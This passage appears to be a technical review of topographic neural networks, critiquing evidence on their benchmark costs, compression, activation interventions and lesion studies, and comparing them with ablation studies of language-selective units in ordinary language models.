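OmniBench consists of multiple-choice questions that require a model to combine an image, a sound recording and text. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested three models on 1,142 questions. Topo-Omni answered 500 correctly, a control fine-tuned without the spatial loss answered 499, and the original Qwen model answered 495 (43.35%). No difference was significant, either overall or for questions about music, speech or other sounds.

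The significance test used, McNemar's test, depends only on the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. The published p-value of 0.405 and Topo-Omni's five-question lead over the original model together imply that there were 23 such questions, 14 that only Topo-Omni answered correctly and 9 that only the original model did. The models were both right or both wrong on the other 98% of the benchmark.

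AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that spatial organisation came at "no measurable cost". The same scores would be stronger evidence for this if the model had been pretrained with the spatial loss, because it would have had to learn all its abilities under that constraint. Topo-Omni already had its abilities and only had to keep them through a short fine-tuning on the original model's captions. Its added matrices can also satisfy much of the spatial loss without changing what the model computes.

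A benchmark of 1,142 difficult questions could also easily fail to detect an 11.5% increase in Topo-Omni's perplexity on ordinary text. The spatial loss raised TopoLM's perplexity by that much, and GLUE did not detect it. Measuring the loss of all three models on the same held-out text would take little compute and be far more sensitive.

### Few runs and small models

Each score above comes from a single trained model, so it is unclear how much of a two- or three-point gap is due to chance. Researchers have been more thorough with vision models, which take less compute to train. Truong and Hasson trained ten small image classifiers at each setting of their losses, 120 topographic networks in all.

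Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained a vision transformer three times at each of three smoothing strengths. Average accuracy at classifying photographs into 100 categories was 61.2% without smoothing, 61.4% with weak smoothing and 59.6% with strong smoothing. The standard deviation between runs at the same strength was 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the drop with strong smoothing is probably real. They call their penalty TopoLoss, but it is the squared difference between the weights of adjacent units, not a comparison with a blurred copy.

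Scale is a bigger gap in the evidence. TopoLM and the TopoNets language models have only about 125 to 130 million parameters, and Topo-Omni, with 3 billion, got its abilities from ordinary pretraining. Deb and colleagues expect no difficulty applying TopoLoss to larger architectures such as LLaMA, and they propose working out scaling laws for topographic networks. As of December 2026, no study of scaling laws for topographic language models appears to exist.

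### Effective dimensionality

Deb and colleagues argue that topography makes a model's representations simpler. They measured effective dimensionality (ED), which is how many independent directions a layer's activations vary in. Across their language models, ED fell as smoothness rose, with a correlation of −0.96. ED was not significantly correlated with BLiMP accuracy (a correlation of 0.37), so they conclude that topography, rather than poor performance, lowers ED.

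Part of this relation follows from the definitions. If all $n$ units in a layer have the same variance, the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to $n$ and their squares add up to the sum of all squared correlations, so

$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}^2}$$

ED is then 1 divided by the average squared correlation between units. An ED of 40 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.16, and an ED of 20 to about 0.22. The smoothness score is also calculated from correlations between units, so a loss that makes many neighbours strongly correlated tends to raise smoothness and lower ED.

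The relation is also less regular than a correlation of −0.96 suggests. In an appendix, Deb and colleagues report that ED in the GPT-Neo models rose from the control to $\tau = 1$ and fell only from $\tau = 5$ onwards. The main correlation may miss this rise by leaving out the paper's two controls, since its p-value of 0.0005 fits a calculation with seven models, the number of topographic language models in the paper. If the controls were left out, the correlation shows that stronger smoothing gives lower ED than weaker smoothing, but not that weak smoothing gives lower ED than none.

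Ranka and colleagues found a steadier decline. In one layer of their vision transformer, the average number of principal components needed to cover 95% of the variance fell from 167 without smoothing to 158 with weak smoothing and 142 with strong smoothing. Weak smoothing lowered the number without reducing accuracy, which supports the view that smoothing lowers dimensionality directly.

A low ED doesn't show that a model doesn't need its low-variance directions. Truong and Hasson's networks with activation smoothing had an ED of about 1, yet the differences between categories lay in the small amount of variation outside the main direction.

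### Pruning small weights

To test whether TopoNets could be compressed, Deb and colleagues set up to 80% of the weights to zero, smallest first, without retraining. Performance fell less in the TopoNets than in the controls, for both image and language models. They infer that TopoNets have sparser weights, meaning more of them are close to zero and contribute little.

Duplication between neighbouring units could also explain the result. Truong and Hasson argue that topographic networks in general are more redundant than controls of the same size because their units are correlated, so they can lose more before their performance suffers. On this view, the topographic model's tolerance for pruning is partly a sign that it used its parameters less efficiently.

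The plots show the change in performance from a baseline, not the scores themselves. If the baseline is each model's own score before pruning, a TopoNet could lose less than the control and still score lower afterward. Zeros scattered through a matrix save memory or time only if the software and hardware can skip them.

### Shrinking the sheet

The second compression test, downsampling, depends on how the units are laid out. Deb and colleagues shrink the sheet of weights in the first matrix of each MLP, as one would shrink a photograph, so that one set of weights replaces those of several adjacent units. The model multiplies the input by this smaller matrix, enlarges the result to the original number of units and adds each unit's own bias. The result changes little if neighbouring units had nearly the same weights.

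In GPT-Neo-125M, shrinking these layers by 80% reduces the whole model by 19%, from 125.6 million parameters to 102.3 million. The overall saving is much smaller because the method compresses only 12 matrices of $768 \times 3{,}072$ weights each, which together hold 28.3 million weights, or 23% of the model.

Deb and colleagues report that the GPT-Neo TopoNets kept their performance well when downsampled, especially with strong smoothing. Among the NanoGPT models, the version with $\tau = 50$ did far better after downsampling than the control or the versions with $\tau$ of 0.5 and 1. The validation loss axis on the NanoGPT plot goes up to 14, so at least one downsampled model seems to have done worse than uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary, which would give a loss of 10.8. In convolutional networks, downsampling reduced performance to zero.

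The control can hardly do well on this test. Its units are in an arbitrary order, so shrinking its sheet blends the weights of unrelated units. A fairer comparison would give the control a compression method that doesn't depend on order, such as low-rank factorisation, which replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. For a $768 \times 3{,}072$ weight matrix, two matrices of rank 117 have about as many parameters as the sheet has after an 80% reduction. Alternatively, the comparison could use an ordinary model trained from the start with 102 million parameters.

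The paper tests neither of these, nor any standard method for compressing language models. The simplest is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At 16 bits per weight, the full GPT-Neo model takes 251 MB, and downsampling reduces that to 205 MB. Quantizing the full model to 8 bits per weight would reduce it to 126 MB, and 8-bit quantization often causes little loss of quality. The pruning method SliceGPT removed up to 25% of the parameters of a much larger model with no spatial layout.

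Ordinary models can also keep their similarity to the brain when compressed. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B had brain-alignment scores of 0.907 to 0.910 with up to half of its weights pruned, and 0.930 to 0.933 with two methods of quantization. Heavier pruning and a third quantization method, GPTQ, did more damage. These results show that topographic models are not the only ones that tolerate moderate pruning, though the scores don't measure how well the compressed models predict text.

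Quantization and downsampling could be combined, and a smooth sheet might be easier to quantize because neighbouring weights have similar values. No published study appears to have tested this.

### The computing cost of each method

TopoLM's loss compares pairs of units, and a layer with $n$ units has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A TopoLM layer has 306,936 pairs, and a layer of 4,096 units would have about 8.4 million. Comparing units only within five neighbourhoods per layer avoids most of this work.

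A rough count shows how much this saves. Correlating every pair takes about $n^2$ multiplications per token, and a standard transformer block has about $12n^2$ weights, each of which takes one multiplication per token. With two sheets per block, comparing all pairs would therefore add about 17% to the forward pass. Five neighbourhoods of 121 units take $5 \times 121^2$, or about 73,000, multiplications per sheet, which adds only 2%. (This ignores the cost of comparing tokens in attention and assumes that the correlations use every token.)

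The number of pairs and the number of weights in a block both grow with $n^2$, so comparing all pairs would take a similar share of the computation in a wider model. Comparing pairs within only five neighbourhoods would take a smaller share but cover less of the sheet. In a layer of 4,096 units, five neighbourhoods would include less than half a percent of the pairs in each batch, compared with 12% in TopoLM. A large model might need more neighbourhoods to become equally smooth.

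Topo-Omni needs sampling because its 100 blocks have roughly 150,000 units on one joined sheet, which makes about 11 billion pairs. Storing one correlation per pair would take about 45 GB, so AlKhamissi and colleagues sample 100 neighbourhoods per training step.

TopoLoss needs less compute than a loss that compares activations, because it compares weights. It blurs each sheet of weights once per update, however many tokens are in the batch. Deb and colleagues reported an overhead of 1–2% in preliminary tests but did not give the hardware or batch size. This percentage should fall as batches grow, because the rest of the training step takes longer while the blurring time stays the same.

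TopoLM's loss and TopoLoss don't slow down a finished model, because both are used only in training. Topoformer's spatial querying adds a multiplication by the fixed matrix $M$, which increases the computation in a standard block by about 8% if the software treats $M$ as a full matrix. Multiplying $M$ into the matrix that produces the queries after training removes this extra step.

The two matrices that Topo-Omni adds to each block require more computation, about a sixth of that used by a standard block, and a new pseudo-inverse after each training update. If $W$ is invertible, the matrices cancel and can be removed without changing the model's answers, but they are needed for intervening on a patch of the sheet.

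## Driving and suppressing patches of topographic models

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested whether Topo-Omni depends on its clusters by changing the activity of chosen units, though only for vision.

### Pushing Topo-Omni towards and away from faces

The intervention uses a category vector, which records how the chosen units' average response to one category differs from their average response to everything else:

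$$\mathbf{v}_c = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_c - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_c$ is the units' average activation for localizer stimuli in category $c$, such as faces, and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{other}}$ is their average for all other categories combined. The researchers add $\lambda\mathbf{v}_c$ to those units' activations while the model processes a new stimulus. A positive $\lambda$ drives the units towards the category, and a negative $\lambda$ suppresses it. For faces, setting $\lambda = 1$ shifts the average non-face response to the average face response. The method adapts contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues used in 2024 to steer Llama 2, an ordinary language model.

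AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision encoder. Accuracy on faces fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects remained largely intact. Suppressing the units selective for bodies, scenes or objects reduced accuracy on faces only slightly. The paper calls the lost ability "face identification", but the test seems to measure whether the model can tell that an image shows a face, not whose face it is.

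The driving experiments varied the share of face-selective units from 5% to 30%. At 15%, the model labeled nearly every stimulus as a face. Driving the units for bodies, scenes and objects had a similar but much weaker effect. Differences in selectivity may explain this, because a category vector made from smaller differences in response shifts the activations less. The average responses of the face units to faces and other stimuli differed by 0.36 standard deviations. The corresponding differences were 0.21 for the body and scene units and 0.14 for the object units.

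AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the category-selective regions are "both necessary and sufficient for category-level perception". The evidence that they are sufficient comes mostly from faces.

The body-selective cluster responded to faces about as strongly as to bodies, yet suppressing body-selective units left face recognition almost intact. The body vector contrasts bodies with all other categories, including faces, so it probably had a weaker effect on units that respond to both.

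### Why suppression differs from disabling units

Subtracting a category vector shifts a unit's activity by a fixed amount, whereas disabling the unit removes all variation in its activity. Take an invented unit that averages 3 for faces and 1 for other pictures, so that its entry in the face vector is 2:

| Intervention (invented numbers) | Faces | Other pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
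| None | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Subtract the face vector | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Set the unit to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If later layers treat any value above 2 as a sign of a face, the model stops identifying faces after the subtraction. But the unit still separates faces from other pictures as well as before, and a threshold of 0 would recover the distinction. Setting the unit to zero instead removes the distinction from that unit.

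Suppression may therefore have stopped Topo-Omni from answering "face" without removing its information about faces. The near-zero accuracy fits this explanation, since if the model was choosing among four categories and had lost the information, it would have scored about 25% by guessing. But it could also have scored near zero by consistently mistaking faces for something else, such as bodies, so the score alone doesn't show that the information remained. A better test would check whether the model still gives "face" a higher probability for faces than for other stimuli after suppression, even if it never chooses that answer.

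It is also less surprising than it looks that the model can still recognize the other categories. When the picture shows a house, pushing the model away from "face" leaves the correct answer available and even removes a competing one. Disabling the units could harm recognition of the other categories more, because face-selective units may also carry information about them.

Nor does the intervention depend on the sheet. Topo-Omni multiplies each token's vector $\mathbf{h}$ by a matrix $W$ to place it on the sheet, then maps it back. If $\mathbf{v}$ has zeros for all the units left alone and $W$ is invertible, the next block receives

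$$W^{-1}(W\mathbf{h} + \lambda\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{h} + \lambda W^{-1}\mathbf{v}$$

Pushing the selected units in a block is the same as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream. Adding that vector directly, without the added matrices, would give the same answers.

### Units chosen by their responses

AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units by selectivity and did not require them to be adjacent. Shuffling the positions of all the units after training would not change which units the procedure picks or what effect it has. The experiment therefore tests whether face-selective units matter, but it does not test the role of a patch of the sheet.

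It is also unclear how many units they changed. The results section refers to the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision encoder, but the methods section refers to the top 10% of units within the face-selective region. The encoder has 32 blocks of 1,280 units, or 40,960 in total, and the face region in the localizer analysis had 339, so 10% could mean about 4,100 units or about 34. Losing face recognition by changing 34 units would be a far more striking result than losing it by changing 4,100.

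The paper argues that ordinary networks have no localized target for such an intervention because their selective units are scattered, though its discussion acknowledges that functional localizers allow similar ablations in non-topographic models. Scattered units are harder to reach with an electrode, but a programmer can change any set of units in a model equally easily.

The supplement reports no matching intervention on the control fine-tuned without the spatial loss. That control had about as many selective units, with similar selectivity, so suppressing them might well have had the same effect. The paper also reports no intervention on random units. Suppressing the units for other categories partly makes up for this, but their category vectors were probably smaller, so suppressing the same number of units may not have disturbed the model equally.

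### Interventions by location in vision models

Vision researchers have gone further because they have results from monkey experiments to reproduce in models. *Selective behavioral deficits from focal inactivation of primate inferior temporal (IT) cortex* (Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo, 2018) proposed using the effects of silencing small areas of IT cortex as a quantitative test for models of object recognition.

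Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024) used a TDANN, the topographic vision model whose loss TopoLM adapts, to simulate three ways of changing activity at a location in IT: electrical stimulation, silencing neurons with light, and silencing them with the drug muscimol. They set the strength and spread of each simulated intervention from measurements of neurons, without fitting anything to the monkeys' behaviour.

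The TDANN reproduced the main finding in all five comparisons with four monkey studies, which covered judging the sex of a face, sorting objects, detecting faces and telling faces apart. With a random layout, the model reproduced only one of the five findings. A match means that the effect had the same direction or pattern, not necessarily the same size. The matches are for images on the side of the visual field opposite the treated half of the brain.

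This tests the effect of location, since the simulated current or drug affects whatever lies nearby. A random layout mixes units with different preferences at every location, so changing activity in one patch has no consistent effect. But the result doesn't show that spatial training changed what the network computes. To show that, Schrimpf and colleagues would have needed a third model, an ordinary network whose units were rearranged after training to put similar ones together. They also mention a baseline trained only to classify, but it isn't clear whether that is the model with the random layout.

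In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, presented at ICLR 2026, Johannes Mehrer and colleagues used TDANNs to plan experiments on two macaques. They trained 43 candidate models and recorded the monkeys' IT responses to 4,000 images. They placed a simulated grid of 64 electrodes on a model's sheet, choosing the position and orientation at which the simulated electrodes' responses best matched those of the real ones. This gave every real electrode a counterpart in the model.

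The simulated current adds activity that fades with distance $d$ from the electrode:

$$\Delta r(d) = A\,e^{-d/\lambda(I)}$$

The peak $A$ rises with the pulse rate up to a limit of 200 spikes per second, and the distance $\lambda(I)$ grows with the current $I$. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in Topo-Omni.) Units receive 37% of the peak at a distance of $\lambda(I)$ and 14% at twice that distance. Stimulation therefore affects neighbours whether or not they share the target's preference, whereas the Topo-Omni researchers could select individual units.

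In each trial, a monkey saw one image from a sequence of seven that changed gradually, then chose which end of the sequence the image resembled more. The researchers stimulated one electrode in half of the trials and measured how far the choices shifted.

| Experiment | Did the model predict which sites had larger effects? | Did stimulation shift choices in the intended direction overall? |
|---|---|---|
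| 1, two monkeys | Yes, correlations of 0.58 and 0.53 | No significant shift |
| 2, one monkey | No, correlation of 0.09 | Yes, p = 0.043 |

The correlation of 0.09 comes from the study's 2025 preprint. Neither experiment produced both desired results, and the second involved only nine sites. The researchers blame the implants' declining signal quality. They have since removed the implants, so they can't repeat the experiments with the same setup.

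They also didn't test whether the layout was necessary. A matched network without a spatial loss predicted one monkey's IT responses about as well as the TDANNs, but they didn't use it to plan any stimulation. They leave "the relevance of topography in the first place" to future work.

In a further test, done only in the models, the researchers stimulated a face-selective location and used image generators to turn the altered activity into pictures. In one picture, a cat's tail became a second face. Stimulating locations with little face selectivity did not reliably add faces. They also shuffled the added activity among the units, which kept its overall strength but destroyed its spatial pattern. They show the results of this control only as example pictures and do not report how often faces appeared.

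The closest precedent for removing a patch is Blauch and colleagues' Interactive Topographic Network (ITN). Disabling the area around its peak of face selectivity had about the same effect as disabling the most face-selective units regardless of location. Carnegie Mellon University reports that lesions to the object and scene areas also hurt performance most on the matching category. Blauch said in an interview on the university's site that the harm to other categories was small by comparison.

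### A gap in the language research

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have driven, suppressed or disabled contiguous patches in TopoLM, the TopoNets language models, Topoformer or any later topographic language model. The Topo-Omni interventions did not include the clusters in the model's language module.

Rathi and colleagues have already identified contiguous language-selective clusters in TopoLM. Setting the units in those clusters to their average activity and rerunning the grammar tests would be a simple first lesion study. It would not show whether any effect came from the patch's location, the units' selectivity or the number of units removed.

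### An experiment with patches of equal size

A decisive experiment would cover the whole sheet instead of starting with clusters that already look meaningful. Each of TopoLM's 24 sheets has 28 by 28 units, which divide into 16 patches of 7 by 7, for 384 patches in all. Researchers would disable each patch in turn by holding its 49 units at their average activity, then score several abilities. If $s_a$ is the intact model's score on ability $a$, $s_{p,a}$ is its score without patch $p$, and $g_a$ is the score from guessing, the share of the ability lost is

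$$L_{p,a} = \frac{s_a - s_{p,a}}{s_a - g_a}$$

A drop from 0.90 to 0.70 on a test where guessing gives 0.50 is a loss of 50%, because the advantage over guessing falls from 0.40 to 0.20. Dividing by the original advantage helps compare results across easy and hard tests.

Each ability should be tested with more than one task. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) found that when removing a set of attention heads caused a particular impairment on one task, it rarely caused the same impairment on another. If a patch matters for subject-verb agreement, driving or suppressing it should affect agreement in several kinds of sentence, not just in one benchmark's template.

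Testing every patch would require modest compute. Running all 67,000 sentence pairs of the BLiMP grammar test once per patch would take roughly 500 million tokens, about a twentieth of TopoLM's training sample, and would need no weight updates.

Three comparisons would help to explain any damage.

As a control, researchers would disable 49 random units from the same sheet and repeat this many times. This is necessary because random lesions in ordinary models sometimes have the same effect as targeted ones and sometimes don't. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), disturbing random units reproduced patients' overall error patterns just as well as disturbing units chosen with a localizer. But in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), one targeted lesion cut the average response length from 27.4 to 2.9, while random lesions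 of the same size left it at 27.3. Drawing the units from the same sheet also keeps the effect of damaging a critical layer from being mistaken for an effect specific to the patch. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) handles this risk by spreading lesions across layers.

Disabling the 49 units most selective for an ability, wherever they are on the sheet, would show whether a unit's location matters beyond its selectivity. If this damages the ability much more than disabling any single patch does, no single patch contains all the units the ability depends on.

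In a non-topographic control, a patch is just a random set of units. A fairer test would first rearrange the trained control's units so that similar ones are adjacent, which leaves its weights and answers unchanged, and then disable patches of the same size. In Topo-Omni, zeroing a patch deletes a subspace of the residual stream, so the control would also need a learned change of basis.

The rearranged control matters because patches can do more damage than random units without containing any particular capability. Suppose that a later unit simply adds up the activity of $k$ units, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair. The variance of their sum is

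$$k + k(k-1)\rho$$

The variance of this sum is 1,225 for 49 neighbours with a correlation of 0.5, and about 167 for 49 scattered units with a correlation of 0.05. Disabling the patch therefore removes about seven times as much variance. It also removes neighbours that might have backed one another up. A large total loss is therefore not enough evidence for a localized capability. The evidence has to show that disabling the patch harms some abilities more than others.

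The table below gives invented results for agreement and arithmetic in a hypothetical model. Each number is the share of the ability lost, and the number of disabled units is the same in every row.

| Units disabled (invented results) | Localized: agreement | Localized: arithmetic | Distributed: agreement | Distributed: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 70% | 5% | 12% | 10% |
| Patch B | 4% | 65% | 9% | 13% |
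| Random units | 5% | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| Most selective for agreement | 74% | 6% | 16% | 12% |
| Best agreement patch in the rearranged control | 20% | 15% | 13% | 11% |

In the localized case, intervening on patch A mainly harms agreement, and intervening on patch B mainly harms arithmetic. Both results are needed to show localization, because the result for patch A alone might only mean that agreement is easier to disrupt. In the distributed case, intervening on any set of units harms both abilities a little.

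The last row shows whether spatial training caused the localization. If suppressing the best patch in the rearranged control also removed 70% of agreement and 5% of arithmetic, agreement would be localized in both models, and the spatial loss would not explain it.

With 384 patches, some will look specific by chance, so researchers should choose the best patch using half of the test questions and measure its effect on the other half. They should also repeat the experiment on several separately trained models. Each model should have similarly specific patches, though not necessarily in the same places.

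Disabling a single patch in TopoLM might cause only a small loss even if the ability is not spread across the whole network, because the patch affects only one layer's output and other layers may supply the same information. Researchers could test this by disabling the best patch in all 24 sheets at once (1,176 units) and comparing the effect with disabling 49 random units in each sheet. If agreement disappeared only in the combined patch lesion and arithmetic survived, agreement would be localized within each layer but duplicated across layers.

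## Ablation studies of language models without a spatial layout

Researchers can credit a spatial loss with localizing an ability only if the ability is less localized in models trained without it. Even in these models, zeroing a well-chosen set of about one in a thousand units can badly damage grammar. It is much less clear that those units are specialised for grammar, or for language at all.

### The language network of ordinary models

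In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) ran the neuroscience localizer on ordinary language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words and recorded the activation of every unit at the output of every block. They ranked the units by the t-value for larger activations on sentences than on non-words. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 blocks of 4,096 units, so its top 1% is 1,310 units. Two of the paper's four authors later worked on Topo-Omni.

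The researchers zeroed the top-ranked units in ten models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, with three draws per model. These are the average scores of the ten models on the BLiMP grammar test, where guessing gives 50%:

| Share of units zeroed | Language-selective units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
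| None | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| 0.125% | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| 0.25% | 67.7% | 82.5% |
| 0.5% | 62.9% | 82.0% |
| 1% | 58.7% | 80.8% |

Ablating the top 0.125% reduced the models' advantage over guessing by a third, and ablating the top 1% reduced it by almost three quarters. Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" after its top 1% was ablated, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when a random 1% was ablated instead.

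Results varied widely between models. Gemma-2B fell from 81.1% to 56.3% after losing 46 units, while LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct fell by only 2.3 points after losing 163. Gemma-2B was also the only model that random lesions hurt badly, averaging 72.2% after losing a random 1% of its units. One of its three random draws may have included a few essential units.

A 7-by-7 patch of TopoLM contains 0.26% of its units. In the ordinary models, zeroing the most selective 0.25% of units removed nearly half of the accuracy above chance, so a large drop in grammar performance after disabling one patch wouldn't distinguish a topographic model from an ordinary one. The comparison is loose because the lesions in the ordinary models delete everything that earlier layers wrote to a coordinate of the residual stream, while those in TopoLM delete only one layer's contribution.

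Grammar would count as a localized capability only if a model's other capabilities survived a lesion to its language units. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that these capabilities don't survive. Without those units, a model can't understand a question, so it fails every task posed in words. People with damage to the language network, by contrast, can often still do arithmetic or reason about other people's beliefs.

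The researchers also looked for units specialised for difficult problems, by contrasting hard and easy sums, and for theory of mind, using the contrast described earlier. They reported units specialised for difficult problems in only three of ten models, and for theory of mind in only four. On a test of reasoning about beliefs, the average score dropped from 64.9% to 60.0% when they zeroed the top 1% of theory-of-mind units, and to 60.1% when they zeroed random units. In Qwen2.5-3B, the score was far lower after zeroing random units (53.5%) than after zeroing the selected ones (66.8%).

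Comparison with random units may also confound the effect of language-selective units with the effect of their layers, because language-selective units cluster in certain layers and the random units come from the whole model. Spreading lesions across layers, as in the multilingual study described earlier, reduces this risk.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle object that the experiment may have found outlier neurons instead of a language network. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and storing these values less precisely can ruin a model. Zeroing these units might therefore damage everything the model does.

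Zeroing a few very large units can also change the values that later layers receive from the other units, because the model normalises the vector before each layer. Normalisation commonly divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, a measure of their typical size. Suppose that 20 of a layer's 4,096 units are 20 times as large as the rest. Zeroing those 20 makes the vector much shorter, so normalisation scales the other 4,076 units up to 1.72 times their usual values. Every later computation that uses the vector then gets unusual input, whatever the 20 units represented.

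Hanna and colleagues add that methods based on activation differences tend to select outlier units because their activations are large. This doesn't quite apply to the localizer, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-value unchanged. Outliers could still rank highly if their activations differ reliably between ordinary text and strings of non-words, and AlKhamissi and colleagues don't report how many of their selected units are outliers. They did show that the units respond more strongly to language than to equations, computer code or random characters, which is evidence that the units are selective, but the objection concerns the damage caused by ablating them.

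The size of the damage depends on what replaces a unit's activation. Zero ablation sets it to 0, mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over many inputs, and resampling ablation gives it the value it had on a different input. Take an invented unit that averages 10 after singular subjects and 12 after plural ones, in a sentence with a plural subject:

| Ablation | New value | Effect on what later layers receive |
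|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | Plural signal |
| Zero | 0 | No signal, and the usual level of about 11 is gone |
| Mean | 11 | No signal |
| Resampling from a singular sentence | 10 | Singular signal |

If later layers depend on the unit's usual activation of about 11 for reasons unrelated to grammar, zeroing the unit could make the model produce nonsense, and a researcher might conclude that the unit is essential to language. Mean ablation would make the model only slightly worse at choosing between "is" and "are".

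Mean ablation can also create unusual states. A unit that is 0 half the time and 20 the other half has a mean of 10, a value it never takes. Resampling uses only values that the unit does take, although they may not fit with the values of its neighbours. With resampling, the result also depends on the replacement sentence. Swapping in the unit's value from another plural sentence would show no effect on agreement, even if the unit were essential to it.

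The random control is inconclusive because a small random sample will usually miss the outliers. A better control would zero random units with equally large activations.

### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Hanna and colleagues prefer to look for circuits. A circuit is the smallest part of a model that can still perform a task when everything else is disabled. Lesioning units can show that they are necessary for the task, but a circuit must also be sufficient for it.

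They treated each attention head and each MLP as a node, and each route by which one feeds another as an edge. To test a circuit for subject-verb agreement, they ran the model on "The keys on the cabinet", but gave every edge outside the circuit its activations from "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit contains everything relevant, the model should still prefer "are". They measured this as

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

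where $m$ is the intact model's preference for the right answer, $m_C$ is its preference when only the circuit works normally, and $m_\emptyset$ is its preference when every edge has the altered activations. A perfect circuit scores 1. For each task, the researchers took the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85.

The study covered five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as agreement and plurals, and five tested its use, such as recalling capital cities or tracking which object is in which box. If models had a language network like the brain's, the circuits for the tasks on form should be mostly the same.

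| Pair of tasks | Median overlap between circuits | Median score of one circuit on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. The formal circuits overlapped barely more with each other than with the functional ones, which counts against a single language region. However, they were better at each other's tasks, and when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own group. Hanna and colleagues take this as evidence of some shared mechanisms for grammar. The evidence is weak because a formal circuit typically recovered only 11% of the performance on another formal task.

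Agreement circuits contained 0.71% of the model's edges on average. But each circuit included every MLP, and when the researchers selected whole nodes instead of edges, a circuit took up about a quarter of the model. Circuits made of single neurons were closer in size to the node circuits than to the edge circuits. So a lesion of 0.1% of the units can break a model's grammar even though grammar depends on a far larger share of the model.

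### Units for grammatical agreement

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) applied the localizer method to narrower abilities in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. The researchers used BLiMP, which covers 67 grammatical phenomena with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. For each phenomenon, they used half of the pairs to find the units whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then zeroed those units and measured accuracy on the other half.

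| Share of units zeroed | Accuracy lost, selected units | Accuracy lost, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 1% | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 5% | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |

At 1%, Gemma and Mistral account for most of the effect, losing 20.9 and 12.7 points. The other five models lost an average of 3.9, and DeepSeek lost only 0.8. The selected units were nevertheless consistent. When the researchers chose units separately using each half of the sentence pairs, the two sets shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon.

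The study partly answers the outlier objection. Tuckute, who worked on both studies, and her colleagues repeated the selection on grammatical sentences with random labels. If the method picked units only because they were unusually large or variable, it should have picked the same ones each time, but the overlap was only 1.03%, about what chance would give. This shows that size alone doesn't get a unit selected, though the selected units could still be unusually large, and zeroing them could still harm unrelated abilities.

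The researchers also tried mean ablation, which lowered scores by 7.88 points for the selected units and 5.82 for random ones. The gap was about 2 points, down from about 6 with zero ablation. But the published description suggests that they averaged over all units in all layers and gave every ablated unit that one value, instead of its own average. In five of the seven models, this value was almost exactly zero, so the test nearly repeated the zero ablation. That would explain why the two methods' results correlated at 0.988 or more in those models. It would also mean that the larger drop from ablating random units, compared with zero ablation, came mainly from GPT-2 XL and Gemma, or from different random draws. Giving each unit its own average would test the objection better.

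*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a smaller result with the same pattern for parts of speech. Ablating key neurons changed the part-of-speech tag in 46.3% of cases for verbs and 22.3% for nouns, compared with under 5% for random neurons.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues' main finding is that different types of agreement share more units with each other than with other grammatical phenomena. English has agreement between subjects and verbs ("the keys are"), between determiners and nouns ("these keys"), and between pronouns and the nouns they refer to ("the girl saw herself"). The top units for one of these types overlapped by 15% to 23% with those for the other types, but by only 6% to 8% with those for grammatical phenomena other than agreement. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. The models therefore seem to have units for agreement in general but none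 for grammar as a whole.

Some of the units shared between types of agreement may be responding to odd sentences. When the researchers replaced a noun or verb to make a sentence strange but still grammatical, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not far below the 15% to 23% overlap between types of agreement.

If the shared units do matter for several types of agreement, disabling the units for one type would probably impair the others. A topographic model would then be more likely to have one region for agreement than a separate region for each rule. But Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured only which units the types share. They didn't disable the units for one type and test the model on another, so their results don't show how large that effect would be.

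Different languages also share some agreement units. In the multilingual Gemma model, agreement units for Russian and English overlapped by 10%, and those for Chinese and English by 2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement. Most units were specific to one language, so a lesion that damages agreement in English might leave agreement in Chinese largely intact.

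### Why larger lesions are less selective

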